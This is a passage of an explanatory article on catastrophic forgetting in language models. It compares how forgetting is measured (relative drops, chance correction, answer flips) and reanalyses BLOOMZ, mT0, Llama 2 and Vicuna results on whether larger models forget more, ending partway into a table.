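# Whether larger language models forget more during continual instruction tuning

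## What is measured when a language model forgets?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up facts, languages and patterns of reasoning. During instruction tuning, it trains on written requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. Chat models go through both stages, and usually another that adjusts their behaviour using people's preferences between answers.

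Language models are often trained further after their initial training. A company may want the model to handle its own kind of document, or a laboratory may want to add a skill without paying for pretraining again. The new training changes the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called parameters) that hold what the model learned earlier, so the model can get worse at things it used to do well. Researchers have known this problem as catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. In the plain sense, forgetting is a fall in performance on something the model could do before the new training, whatever the cause.

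*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that larger pretrained image classifiers lost less of an old task while learning a new one, and that their internal representations of different classes overlapped less. This gave reason to expect that larger language models would also forget less. Some experiments on language models showed the opposite, beginning with *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which found that forgetting increased with model size.

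### A model learns two new tasks

Suppose a developer trains a chat model to simplify text. One training example asks for a simpler version of "A Georgian inscription around the drum attests his name" and gives the answer "A Georgian writing on the drum is his name." After many thousands of such pairs, the developer trains it to write headlines. One example provides a news report about the arrest of anti-nuclear protesters, asks for a title that begins with the word "protesters", and gives the answer "protesters target french research ship". Both examples come from *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2022), which assembled eight tasks of this kind.

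The developer then tests the model, usually on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. The simplification and headline data were not meant to add or remove knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or law, so if the score falls, the model has lost something the developer did not intend to change.

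Continual instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on a sequence of instruction tasks, each without access to the data from earlier ones. The original model M₀ is trained on task 1 to produce M₁, which is trained on task 2 to produce M₂, and so on. Luo and colleagues used five of the tasks from Scialom and colleagues, starting with text simplification and ending with headline generation. Withholding earlier data is realistic because people who fine-tune a released chat model rarely have the data its makers used.

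The developer also has to choose how to train the model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer computing resources. It freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

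LoRA often reduces forgetting. After instruction tuning on code, models in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) scored 0.509 on the retention measure with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports settings in which models trained with LoRA forgot more. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues trained a small model with LoRA that learned less and forgot more.

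Replay relaxes the ban on old data by mixing some of that data, or text that stands in for it, into the new training data. Scialom and colleagues kept almost all of their model's earlier performance by replaying 1% of the old examples, and Marek and colleagues got a similar effect with text the model itself had generated.

### Old tasks and general ability

Once the headline training is over, the developer can check whether the model still simplifies text well, which concerns the target tasks, the ones in the sequence. Or the developer can check whether it still passes the exam, which concerns its general ability, the knowledge and skill it had before the sequence began. A study of forgetting may measure either, and the two have different starting points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, a benchmark with a sequence of eight tasks, give a formula for each. With T tasks in the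 sequence and M general benchmarks:

backward transfer = (1/T) × the sum, over tasks 1 to T−1, of (score at the end − score just after learning that task)

change in general ability = (1/M) × the sum, over the M benchmarks, of (score at the end − score before the sequence)

Negative values mean forgetting in both cases. For the target tasks, however, the baseline is a score the model reached through the training itself, so a model that learned simplification well can lose more of it than one that hardly learned it.

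The two results can have opposite signs. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a mixed sequence of classification and writing tasks. It lost 3.76 points on the tasks it had just learned, while its average on four general benchmarks rose by 4.66. Most of that rise came from a single benchmark, on counting objects, where the score went from 15.09 to 28.09. When each question was preceded by five worked examples, the same training lowered the model's general average by 4.73 points.

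Averaging across benchmarks can also obscure large losses on individual ones. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on their eight tasks with full fine-tuning. Its score fell from 26.08% to 3.49% on grade-school mathematics and from 40.23% to 30.11% on a set of hard reasoning problems. Multilingual question answering and reading comprehension improved by 9.76 and 7.34 points, and two other benchmarks barely changed. The average change across all six was only −2.58 points. *InstructReplay* (2026) uses a stricter rule that counts every gain as zero before averaging, which gives a loss of 5.5 points on these six scores.

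### Four ways to count the loss

Even on a single exam, there are several ways to express a drop in score, and they can rank two models differently. In a hypothetical case, a small model and a large one answer the same 1,000 four-option questions before and after they learn to simplify text and write headlines. The small model gets 340 right before and 280 after, while the large model gets 700 right before and 550 after.

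The absolute drop is the score before minus the score after. It is 6 percentage points for the small model and 15 for the large one.

The relative drop divides that fall by the score before:

relative drop = (before − after) / before

This gives 17.6% for the small model and 21.4% for the large one. Luo and colleagues also use relative drops, but they compute one after every task in the sequence and average them. If the small model gave 310 right answers after the simplification task and 280 after the headline task, its relative drops would be 8.8% and 17.6%, which average 13.2%. A model that declines gradually therefore looks better on their measure than in a comparison of start and finish.

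Both of these measures treat zero as the lowest score, but the practical minimum on a four-option exam is 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The small model started at 34%, so its relative drop cannot exceed about 26% unless it does worse than chance. The same limit for the large model is 64%. A weak model thus looks robust on this measure partly because it started close to chance.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this with a simple assumption: for each question the model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. If it knows a share s of the answers, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the above-chance score:

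above-chance score = (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1)

With four options, correcting for chance changes the small model's 34% to (4 × 0.34 − 1)/3, or 12%, and its 28% to 4%. The large model's scores become 60% and 40%. The small model has lost two thirds of its above-chance score and the large model one third, so the small model now ranks as the one that forgets more.

The correction makes the measurement noisier when a model starts close to chance, because the share it lost then depends on a small number of questions. In the invented exam, sampling noise in the final score alone gives the small model's share a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for the large model's.

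The fourth approach drops the totals and follows each question. Some answers flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, give a real case. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 points, which looks like no forgetting at all. In fact 3.56% of all answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Cho and colleagues therefore also report what share of the initially right answers a model loses:

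share lost = answers that flip from right to wrong / answers right before

Guessing also produces flips from right to wrong. Suppose that in the invented exam the know-or-guess assumption holds exactly and neither model learns any new answers. The small model knew 120 answers and now knows 40. It guesses at the 80 it lost and gets 60 of them wrong. It also guesses, both times, at the 880 it never knew. It gets about 220 of these right the first time, and 165 of those 220 wrong the second time. That makes 225 flips, most of them due to luck. The large model went from 600 known answers to 400, and the same arithmetic gives 150 flips from lost knowledge and 75 from luck, which is also 225 in total.

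Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the lucky flips, which they get by multiplying the share of answers right by chance before training, (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1), by the share wrong afterwards. This leaves 67 flips out of 1,000 for the small model and 180 for the large one. Both are somewhat above the true 60 and 150, because a guess on a four-option question is wrong three times in four, more often than either model is wrong on the exam as a whole. For a fall from 80% to 70% with four options, the paper puts the corrected loss at about 6%, but its own formula gives 8%. The method also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. If a model instead keeps choosing the same option whenever it does not know the answer, the formula subtracts too much.

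| Measure | Small model | Large model | Which lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 6 points | 15 points | Large |
| Relative drop | 17.6% | 21.4% | Large |
| Share of above-chance score lost | 66.7% | 33.3% | Small |
| Right-to-wrong flips, out of all questions | 22.5% | 22.5% | Equal |
| Right-to-wrong flips, out of answers right before | 66.2% | 32.1% | Small |
| Right-to-wrong flips after correction for chance, out of all questions | 6.7% | 18.0% | Large |

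Which row matters depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to install an update cares about the absolute drop, and perhaps more about the scores after the update, which are 550 correct answers for the large model and 280 for the small one. The share of the above-chance score is a better guide to whether size protects what a model has learned, provided the small model started far enough above chance for the share to be meaningful.

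The term "backward transfer" can cause confusion because papers define it differently. Wang and colleagues use it for any effect of later training on earlier tasks, so a negative value means forgetting. Harmon and colleagues count only answers that change from wrong to right, so their figure cannot be negative.

### How much did the model learn in exchange?

A model that barely changes during training will barely forget, so a measure of forgetting is informative only alongside a measure of learning. How much a model forgets for a given amount of learning can vary with the training settings. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to recognise the stance of Chinese social media posts, using the same 1,024 examples at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, the model gained 12.01 points on the new task and kept 97.02% of its previously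 correct answers on four other benchmarks. At thirty times that rate, it gained 9.67 points and kept 82.22%. At a hundred times the lowest rate, it kept only 32.88% and got slightly worse at the new task.

A difference of that size between two settings of one model could easily hide a difference between two models. Ramasesh and colleagues addressed this by trying many learning rates and stopping points for each network, then comparing how well each could do on the old task when performance on the new task was equal. Luo and colleagues used a single learning rate for every model size.

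## Did forgetting grow with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters?

Luo and colleagues trained models from two families on the same sequence of five tasks and reported that forgetting grew with model size in both. Their tables give each model's scores before and after the sequence, so we can check how much of that growth is due to the models and how much to the choice of measure.

### Six models and five tasks

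Four of the models are BLOOMZ models with 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters, and the other two are mT0 models with 1.2 and 3.7 billion. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) introduced both families, which were made by fine-tuning existing multilingual models on xP3, a large collection of tasks in 46 languages with instructions in English. All six models had therefore already been instruction-tuned before the sequence began.

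The BLOOMZ models are built on BLOOM, a decoder-only model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it, while the mT0 models are built on mT5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part processes the whole input and another generates the output.

BLOOMZ suits a study of size because the underlying models, up to 7.1 billion parameters, all trained on the same 341 billion tokens, according to *BLOOM* (2022). However, the larger models got less text for their size, about 48 tokens per parameter at 7.1 billion compared with 320 at 1.1 billion.

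The five tasks always came in the same order:

1. rewriting a text in simpler words
2. replying with empathy to someone who describes an emotional situation
3. writing the question that a given long answer responds to
4. explaining how two sentences relate to each other
5. writing a headline that contains a required word

Luo and colleagues picked tasks that they considered unlike anything in the earlier training of BLOOMZ and mT0. This is doubtful for the first task, simplification, because Sutawika and colleagues list it among the kinds of task they added to their collection. Luo's team trained each model for three passes over each task's data at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Their released code, *Continual Tune*, draws up to 100,000 examples per task.

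After every task, the team tested general ability in three areas. They measured domain knowledge with MMLU, giving five worked examples before each question, and reading comprehension with RACE, a set of four-option questions about passages from school English exams. For reasoning, they combined six tests: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), PIQA (two-option questions about everyday physics), Winogrande (choosing which of two nouns fits a gap), HellaSwag (choosing which of four options continues a scene), MuTual (choosing which of four options continues a conversation), and MathQA (five-option mathematics problems).

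Luo and colleagues call their averaged relative drop FG. If R₀ is a model's score on a test before the sequence and Rₘ its score after task m, then:

FG = the average of (R₀ − Rₘ) / R₀, over the five stages and over all tests in the area

For example, BLOOMZ-7.1B's score on domain knowledge fell from 33.08% to 25.61%, a relative drop of 22.6%, but its FG is only 18.37% because the score declined gradually. Each cell in the table shows FG, then the scores before and after the sequence in brackets, all in per cent.

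| Model | Domain knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 9.54 (27.19 → 23.84) | 6.73 (47.37 → 41.97) | 18.04 (36.77 → 27.28) |
| BLOOMZ-1.7B | 10.72 (28.72 → 24.52) | 6.48 (48.30 → 44.96) | 24.29 (42.65 → 30.09) |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 14.63 (30.04 → 24.29) | 11.09 (56.17 → 47.03) | 27.56 (48.29 → 31.38) |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 18.37 (33.08 → 25.61) | 13.62 (59.15 → 49.24) | 26.75 (48.79 → 33.05) |
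| mT0-1.2B | 9.18 (26.82 → 22.47) | 7.75 (45.43 → 40.22) | 17.45 (35.06 → 29.54) |
| mT0-3.7B | 20.15 (30.99 → 20.14) | 16.73 (48.61 → 38.39) | 28.42 (41.10 → 30.45) |

FG on domain knowledge rises with each increase in model size. In BLOOMZ, FG on reasoning dips slightly at 1.7 billion parameters before it rises, and FG on reading peaks at 3 billion. Still, in all three areas, FG is higher for the largest BLOOMZ model than for the smallest, and higher for the larger mT0 model than for the smaller one.

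Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started with higher scores, while all sizes finished with roughly the same score. On MMLU, that final score is close to the one expected from random guessing.

### How much of the trend comes from the starting scores?

Random guessing gives 25% on MMLU. BLOOMZ-1.1B started only 2.19 points above that and BLOOMZ-7.1B started 8.08 points above it, so the larger model could have a much higher FG.

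If all four BLOOMZ models had lost everything they knew during the first task, dropping to exactly 25% and staying there, their FG values would be 8.1, 13.0, 16.8 and 24.4, from smallest to largest. These values rise more steeply than those in the table, even though every model in this scenario forgets completely, regardless of size. The same calculation for mT0 gives 6.8 and 19.3, close to the reported 9.18 and 20.15.

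The domain knowledge scores are very weak evidence about whether size makes forgetting worse, even though they show the cleanest trend, because five of the six models ended below chance (25%). The sixth, BLOOMZ-7.1B, ended 0.61 points above chance, keeping about 8% of its original above-chance score. If anything, this largest BLOOMZ model did slightly better than the others, but the difference is too small and too close to chance to mean much.

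mT0-3.7B's final MMLU score of 20.14% is too low to be the result of guessing. MMLU has thousands of questions, so a model that picked options at random would score very close to 25%. mT0-3.7B must have systematically chosen wrong answers. The last five points of its fall therefore reflect a change in how it answers, because losing all its knowledge would only have lowered its score to about 25%.

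The reading and reasoning scores are more useful because the models started further above chance. Chance is again 25% for reading. Of the six reasoning tests, three have two options, two have four and one has five, so guessing would score about 36.7% on average. The following table shows how much of its above-chance score each model had lost by the end of the sequence.

| Model | Domain knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
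|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | all | 50% | 81% |
| BLOOMZ-1.7B | all | 29% | 71% |
| BLOOMZ-3B | all | 47% | 73% |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 92% | 44% | 66% |
| mT0-1.2B | all | 59% | 55% |
| mT0-3.7B | all | 86% | 66% |

For BLOOMZ, the trend disappears. On reading, the smallest model lost the largest share and the largest model lost the smallest. On reasoning, the share lost did not clearly rise or fall with model size, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost much less than the next smaller and next larger models.

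The trend holds for mT0, where the larger model lost a larger share on both reading and reasoning. It also appears in the raw scores, without correcting for chance. Before the sequence, mT0-3.7B was ahead of mT0-1.2B in all three areas. Afterwards it was behind on domain knowledge and reasoning, and ahead by less than a point on reading. BLOOMZ-7.1B, by contrast, stayed ahead of BLOOMZ-1.1B in every area, though its lead shrank from 11.78 to 7.27 points on reasoning and from 12.02 to 5.77 on reading.

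The chance level for reasoning is approximate. More BoolQ questions have the answer "yes" than "no", so a model that always answers "yes" scores above 50%. If the true chance level for the six tests were two points higher, the smallest BLOOMZ model would have lost about 62% of its above-chance reasoning score and the largest about 48%. The larger mT0 model would still have lost more than the smaller one.

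Start and end scores also leave out the stages in between, which FG includes. Multiplying FG by the starting score and dividing by the distance between the starting score and chance puts it on the same scale. The result approximates the average share of above-chance score lost over the five stages. For the four BLOOMZ models, in order of size, this share is 56%, 59%, 57% and 55% on reading, which is practically flat, and 30%, 27%, 32% and 36% on reasoning, a slight rise. The conversion is rougher for reasoning because its six tests have different chance levels. For mT0, the share rises from 61% to 73% on reading and from 40% to 68% on reasoning.

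The two calculations differ for BLOOMZ because the smaller model did more of its forgetting late in the sequence. On reading, BLOOMZ-1.1B's loss was 56% on average and 81% at the end, while BLOOMZ-7.1B's was 55% on average and 66% at the end. With fewer tasks, the end scores might have favoured the larger model less.

The social bias results from the same experiments also fit the explanation based on starting scores. Luo and colleagues measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely, so 50% means no preference. The BLOOMZ models' starting scores do not rise steadily with size (61.07, 65.18, 63.90 and 65.82), and FG shows no trend either (6.27, 7.78, 2.97 and 7.15). Larger models did not consistently start further from the floor or lose more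 on this measure, but with only four models, this is weak support for the explanation.

Luo and colleagues describe the falling bias scores as a reduction in bias. BLOOMZ-7.1B, for instance, went from preferring the stereotype in 75.0% of sentences about physical appearance to 63.88%. This may be a real improvement, but a model that became worse at telling sentences apart in general would also drift towards 50%, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

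### What the models had learned before the sequence

The starting scores reflect both knowledge from pretraining and skills from the first round of instruction tuning. Luo and colleagues trained two pairs of models on the same sequence, each pair made up of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. One pair is BLOOM and BLOOMZ, both with 7.1 billion parameters. The other is LLaMA-7B, a mainly English model from Meta, and Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by another model.

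| Model | Domain knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 13.54 (29.42 → 24.83) | 6.67 (52.79 → 47.76) | 12.00 (38.25 → 31.55) |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 18.37 (33.08 → 25.61) | 13.62 (59.15 → 49.24) | 26.75 (48.79 → 33.05) |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.57 (37.27 → 24.05) | 31.33 (58.73 → 40.38) | 31.72 (41.36 → 27.62) |
| Alpaca-7B | 18.14 (39.29 → 29.88) | 7.56 (60.11 → 53.68) | 10.31 (44.47 → 37.61) |

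Results from the two pairs conflict on whether earlier instruction tuning protects a model from forgetting. Alpaca lost far less than LLaMA, and Luo and colleagues conclude that general instruction tuning can reduce later forgetting. But BLOOMZ lost more than BLOOM, which they attribute to BLOOMZ's higher starting scores. The conflict remains after correcting for chance. On reading, Alpaca lost 35% of its above-chance score and LLaMA 84%, while BLOOMZ lost 66% and BLOOM 51%.

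During continual tuning, BLOOMZ lost most of the lead over BLOOM that its first round of instruction tuning had given it. The lead fell from 10.54 to 1.50 points on reading, from 6.36 to 1.48 on reasoning, and from 3.66 to 0.78 on domain knowledge.

Some of that lead probably came from training on the same datasets used in the tests. Sutawika and colleagues include RACE, BoolQ and PIQA in xP3, and they held out coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion and inference between sentences. BLOOMZ had therefore most likely trained on questions from the reading test and from two of the six reasoning tests, so a fall in those scores partly measures the loss of gains from that recent fine-tuning.

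This affects the comparison between sizes because Sutawika and colleagues found that the gap between BLOOM and BLOOMZ widened as the models grew, on tasks outside the training data. If the same holds for the tests used here, the larger BLOOMZ models had gained more from their first round of fine-tuning and so had more to lose in the second. The rise of FG with size would then reflect how quickly one round of fine-tuning overwrites another more than how well a large network retains what it learned in pretraining. Running plain BLOOM through the sequence at all four sizes would help separate these explanations, but Luo and colleagues report it only at 7.1 billion parameters.

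These tests cannot separate the two for mT0, because the original model, mT5, has no meaningful score. Sutawika and colleagues note that mT5 is unsuitable for evaluation without fine-tuning.

The four models in the last table are all about the same size, but their FG on domain knowledge ranges from 13.54 to 34.57. This gap is more than twice the gap between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models, which have FGs of 9.54 and 18.37. On reasoning, the four models range from 6.67 to 31.33. In these experiments, FG depended more on the model and how it had been trained than on increasing its size more than sixfold.

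LLaMA's result also doesn't look like ordinary forgetting. Its FG values almost equal its overall relative drops (34.57 against 35.5 on domain knowledge), so nearly all of the loss must have occurred during the first task. It also learned unusually little. On the task of explaining how two sentences relate, its score for similarity to the reference answers rose by 3.50 points, compared with 17.83 for Alpaca and 19.19 for BLOOM. Losing so much while learning so little suggests that the training settings damaged the model. If so, comparing LLaMA with Alpaca overstates the benefit of earlier instruction tuning.

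### Did every size get the same training?

Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for every size, which was reasonable because *BLOOM* reports the same rate for fine-tuning every BLOOMZ model. But during pretraining, the BLOOM team used lower peak learning rates for larger models, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ at 1.1 billion parameters to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 7.1 billion. By that comparison, 2 × 10⁻⁵ is harsher for the large model, at 17% of its pretraining peak compared with 8% for the small one.

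The original recipe also used much larger batches, the sets of examples that the optimizer averages over before each weight update. *BLOOM* gives batches of 1,024 or 2,048 sequences for BLOOMZ, depending on model size. Luo and colleagues mention four examples on each of eight GPUs, for a total of 32. Their script for the 7.1-billion-parameter model in *Continual Tune* accumulates gradients over four such rounds before each update, which makes the batch 128.

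With 128 examples per batch, three passes over 100,000 examples take about 2,300 updates per task, or 11,700 over the sequence. The original fine-tuning of BLOOMZ-7.1B took at most about 3,100 updates at the same learning rate, on a far more varied mixture of data. If the batches really held 32 examples, the sequence had about 47,000 updates. Either way, the models were trained heavily on narrow tasks, which helps to explain why so many of the scores ended near chance. When models of every size lose nearly everything, differences between sizes are hard to see. A lower learning rate could have shown more clearly whether larger models forgot more or less.

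To save resources, Luo and colleagues trained the models of around 1 billion parameters on four GPUs instead of eight, which may have introduced an unintended difference between the sizes. Unless they accumulated gradients over more rounds before each update, these models had batches half as large and twice as many updates. With Adam, the optimizer they used, the length of each step depends mostly on the learning rate, not the size of the gradient, so twice as many steps can move the weights further from where they began.

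This imbalance is reassuring for the original claim, because the small models had lower FG even though their training was probably more disruptive. The same applies to mT0, where the smaller model kept a larger share of its above-chance score. But for BLOOMZ on reading, the extra updates may partly explain why the smallest model lost 81%. The fairer comparison is between the 3- and 7.1-billion-parameter models, which both used eight GPUs. After correction for chance, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 73% on reading and 47% on reasoning, while the 7.1-billion-parameter model lost 66% and 44%. These differences are small, and neither supports the claim that the larger model forgets more.

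BLOOMZ-3B improved more than BLOOMZ-7.1B on all five tasks they were trained on. On simplification, for example, it gained 8.77 points, while the larger model gained 1.98. The smaller model had started lower, and the two finished within two points of each other on every task. So the larger model lost more in absolute terms on domain knowledge and reasoning without learning more. Luo and colleagues do not give these figures for the smaller BLOOMZ models, so the same comparison can't be made for them.

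Luo and colleagues found similar forgetting in BLOOMZ-1.1B and mT0-1.2B but more in mT0-3.7B than in BLOOMZ-3B, and they suggest that decoder-only models retain more. mT0-3.7B also improved less than BLOOMZ-3B on all five tasks. It is unclear whether the design is responsible for these differences. According to Sutawika and colleagues, mT5 had trained on about 1 trillion tokens, roughly three times as many as BLOOM, and with a different objective, filling in missing pieces of text. The growth in forgetting with size holds up only in mT0, so any of these differences could matter for the main question as well.

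All the results come from one order of tasks, a limitation Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Every model went through the same order, so it does not directly favour one size, but it affects how much each task counts. Damage from the first task stays in the average for all five stages unless the model recovers. The tables also give a single figure for each model, with no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the low reasoning loss of BLOOMZ-1.7B is more than run-to-run variation, or how strongly one pair of mT0 models supports a claim about size.

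### The extension to 14 billion parameters

A later version of the study appeared in 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Audio, Speech, and Language Processing*. In its abstract, Luo and colleagues report the same finding for Alibaba's newer Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They again suggest that larger models may forget more because they start with higher scores. The abstract gives no figures for the new experiment.

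This could be stronger evidence than the BLOOMZ results. Qwen2.5 models start much further above chance on MMLU, so a larger loss at 14 billion parameters would be harder to attribute to the 25% floor. The conclusion still depends on the measure. A model that falls from 80% to 60% loses 25% of its score, while one that falls from 65% to 50% loses 23%. If only the score above chance is counted, the first model loses 36% and the second 38%. Harmon and colleagues, who correct for chance and include Qwen2.5 models, found that larger models forget less after instruction tuning. However, they studied the developers' own instruction tuning rather than a sequence of narrow tasks.

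## Do 13-billion-parameter chat models lose more than 7-billion ones?

The BLOOMZ models started too close to chance on MMLU to show clearly how size affects forgetting. Chat models based on Llama 2 are a better test because they start between 47% and 56%. Wang and colleagues trained two pairs of these models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the eight TRACE tasks in sequence. After full fine-tuning, the larger models had lost far more general ability than the smaller ones but had forgotten slightly less of the TRACE tasks.

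One pair is Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The other is Vicuna v1.5, which academic researchers made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on user-shared conversations. Because both pairs start from the same pretrained weights, they are closer to two tests of one model family than to tests of two independent families.

### Eight tasks with 5,000 examples each

Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that most models had probably not trained on, and used 5,000 training examples for each. The order was:

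1. deciding whether a Chinese social media post supports or opposes something (C-STANCE)
2. deciding whether a statement from the US central bank leans towards tighter or looser monetary policy (FOMC)
3. summarising city council meetings (MeetingBank)
4. writing the next line of a Python program (Py150)
5. answering school science questions and giving reasons (ScienceQA)
6. solving arithmetic problems, with only a number as the answer (NumGLUE-cm)
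7. solving a second set of such problems (NumGLUE-ds)
8. rewriting German news articles in simpler language (20Minuten)

For full fine-tuning, the team used a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 examples. The models made one pass over the data for tasks 1, 2 and 5, and five passes for the others. The total was about 1,100 updates, less than a tenth of the lower estimate for Luo and colleagues' sequence. For LoRA, the team used a learning rate ten times higher and three to seven passes per task, for a total of about 1,560 updates. The appendix lists no separate settings for the 13-billion-parameter models and no repeated runs.

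### General ability after full fine-tuning

The team measured general ability on six benchmarks: MMLU, BoolQ, PIQA, BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tests), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages). The table shows percentage scores before and after the sequence.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.56 → 46.43 | 54.61 → 41.88 | 51.28 → 49.46 | 56.16 → 37.93 |
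| BBH | 40.23 → 30.11 | 49.70 → 19.47 | 43.32 → 39.25 | 51.29 → 35.23 |
| GSM8K | 26.08 → 3.49 | 43.14 → 2.12 | 23.65 → 3.87 | 36.09 → 2.81 |
| TyDiQA | 23.47 → 33.23 | 27.65 → 32.27 | 22.38 → 33.92 | 24.89 → 36.86 |
| BoolQ | 70.55 → 77.89 | 81.50 → 82.08 | 78.56 → 77.74 | 82.45 → 83.43 |
| PIQA | 76.22 → 76.50 | 78.24 → 77.15 | 77.42 → 75.73 | 78.89 → 77.86 |
| Average change | −2.58 | −13.32 | −2.77 | −9.27 |

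A higher starting score gives a model more to lose, which Luo and colleagues suggested as the reason for the trend in their models. But it cannot explain why the 13-billion-parameter models here finished below the smaller ones on both MMLU and BBH. On MMLU, the larger Llama 2 model went from 8 points ahead to 4.5 points behind, and the larger Vicuna model went from 5 points ahead to 11.5 points behind.

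The 13-billion-parameter models still lost more after correcting for chance. On MMLU, Llama 2 lost 1% of its above-chance score at 7 billion parameters and 43% at 13 billion, while Vicuna lost 7% and 59%. For BLOOMZ, the same correction had removed the trend of larger models losing more.

A fifth model in the experiment, Baichuan2-7B from the Chinese company Baichuan, started at 53.80% on MMLU, almost level with the larger Llama 2 model, but lost 6.88 points while that model lost 12.73. Baichuan2 had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate size, but it shows that a starting score in the mid-50s doesn't by itself lead to a loss as large as the Llama 2 model's.

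On GSM8K, all four models ended between 2% and 4%, close to the minimum of zero, so the larger models' bigger losses there mostly reflect their higher starting scores. But the gap between sizes also appears without GSM8K. Across the other five benchmarks, the smaller Llama 2 model gained 1.4 points on average and the larger one lost 7.8. For Vicuna, the smaller model gained 0.6 and the larger one lost 4.5.

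There is also some doubt about one of the GSM8K starting scores. Wang and colleagues give 28.8% for the larger Llama 2 model in their abstract but 43.14% in their results tables. If the lower figure is right, the model's average change in general ability is about −10.9 points instead of −13.3, still more than four times the change in the smaller model.

### Did the larger models lose knowledge?

Forgetting alone can't explain some of the larger Llama 2 model's BBH scores. Its accuracy at judging whether a person is telling the truth fell from 92.4% to 4.4%, although guessing between "yes" and "no" would get about 50%. Its accuracy at ordering three objects from a set of clues fell from 75.6% to 1.6%, where guessing would get 33%. The model probably stopped giving its answers in the format the scoring program required.

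This could account for the larger model's lower final score on BBH. Raising every part with fixed answer options that ended below its guessing level up to that level would increase the overall score from 19.47% to about 30%, roughly equal to the smaller model's 30.11%. The same correction might also raise the smaller model's score, but Wang and colleagues list the separate parts only for the 13-billion-parameter model.

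MMLU is less exposed to this problem because the team scored it by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each option, without requiring a written answer. The larger models' final scores were also well above chance. Even so, the MMLU loss may overstate how much knowledge disappeared. On TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions in its own words, the larger Llama 2 model fell from 54.36% to 48.29%, a relative drop of 11%, compared with 23% on MMLU.

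The results for individual MMLU subjects are also uneven. The model's score on college physics rose from 30.39% to 44.12%, while its score on conceptual physics fell from 40.43% to 28.51%. The college physics test has only about 100 questions, so luck may explain part of the rise. The model may also have come to prefer certain option letters, since two of the training tasks ask it to answer A, B or C.

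### The gap nearly closes with LoRA

With LoRA, the average change in general ability was −7.03 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and −7.78 for the 13-billion one. For Vicuna, the changes were −5.31 and −6.81. (Wang and colleagues print −5.13 and −6.18 for Vicuna, but these figures do not match their benchmark scores, and each appears to have two digits swapped.) The larger models still lost more, but the gap was at most 1.5 points, compared with 10.7 and 6.5 under full fine-tuning.

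The direction also varied between benchmarks. On MMLU, the larger Llama 2 model lost slightly less than the smaller one (3.98 points against 4.28), while the larger Vicuna model lost slightly more. On BBH, the larger Llama 2 model lost more than the smaller one (10.72 points against 6.62), while the larger Vicuna model lost less (10.07 against 15.16). In both families, the larger model still scored higher than the smaller one on all six benchmarks after LoRA training.

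The 7-billion-parameter models lost more general ability with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, while the 13-billion-parameter models lost less. If larger models forgot more whenever they learned these tasks, LoRA should also have produced a clearer gap between the two sizes. The large losses at 13 billion parameters seem to come from the combination of model size and this particular form of full fine-tuning, although replaying old data during full fine-tuning did not eliminate the gap in average general ability.

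### The larger models forgot slightly less of the new tasks

On the target tasks, full fine-tuning gives the opposite result. The table shows backward transfer for each task, in percentage points. It omits the last task because no training followed it. The averages over these seven tasks match the figures that Wang and colleagues report, which means they divided by seven, although their formula divides by eight.

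| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
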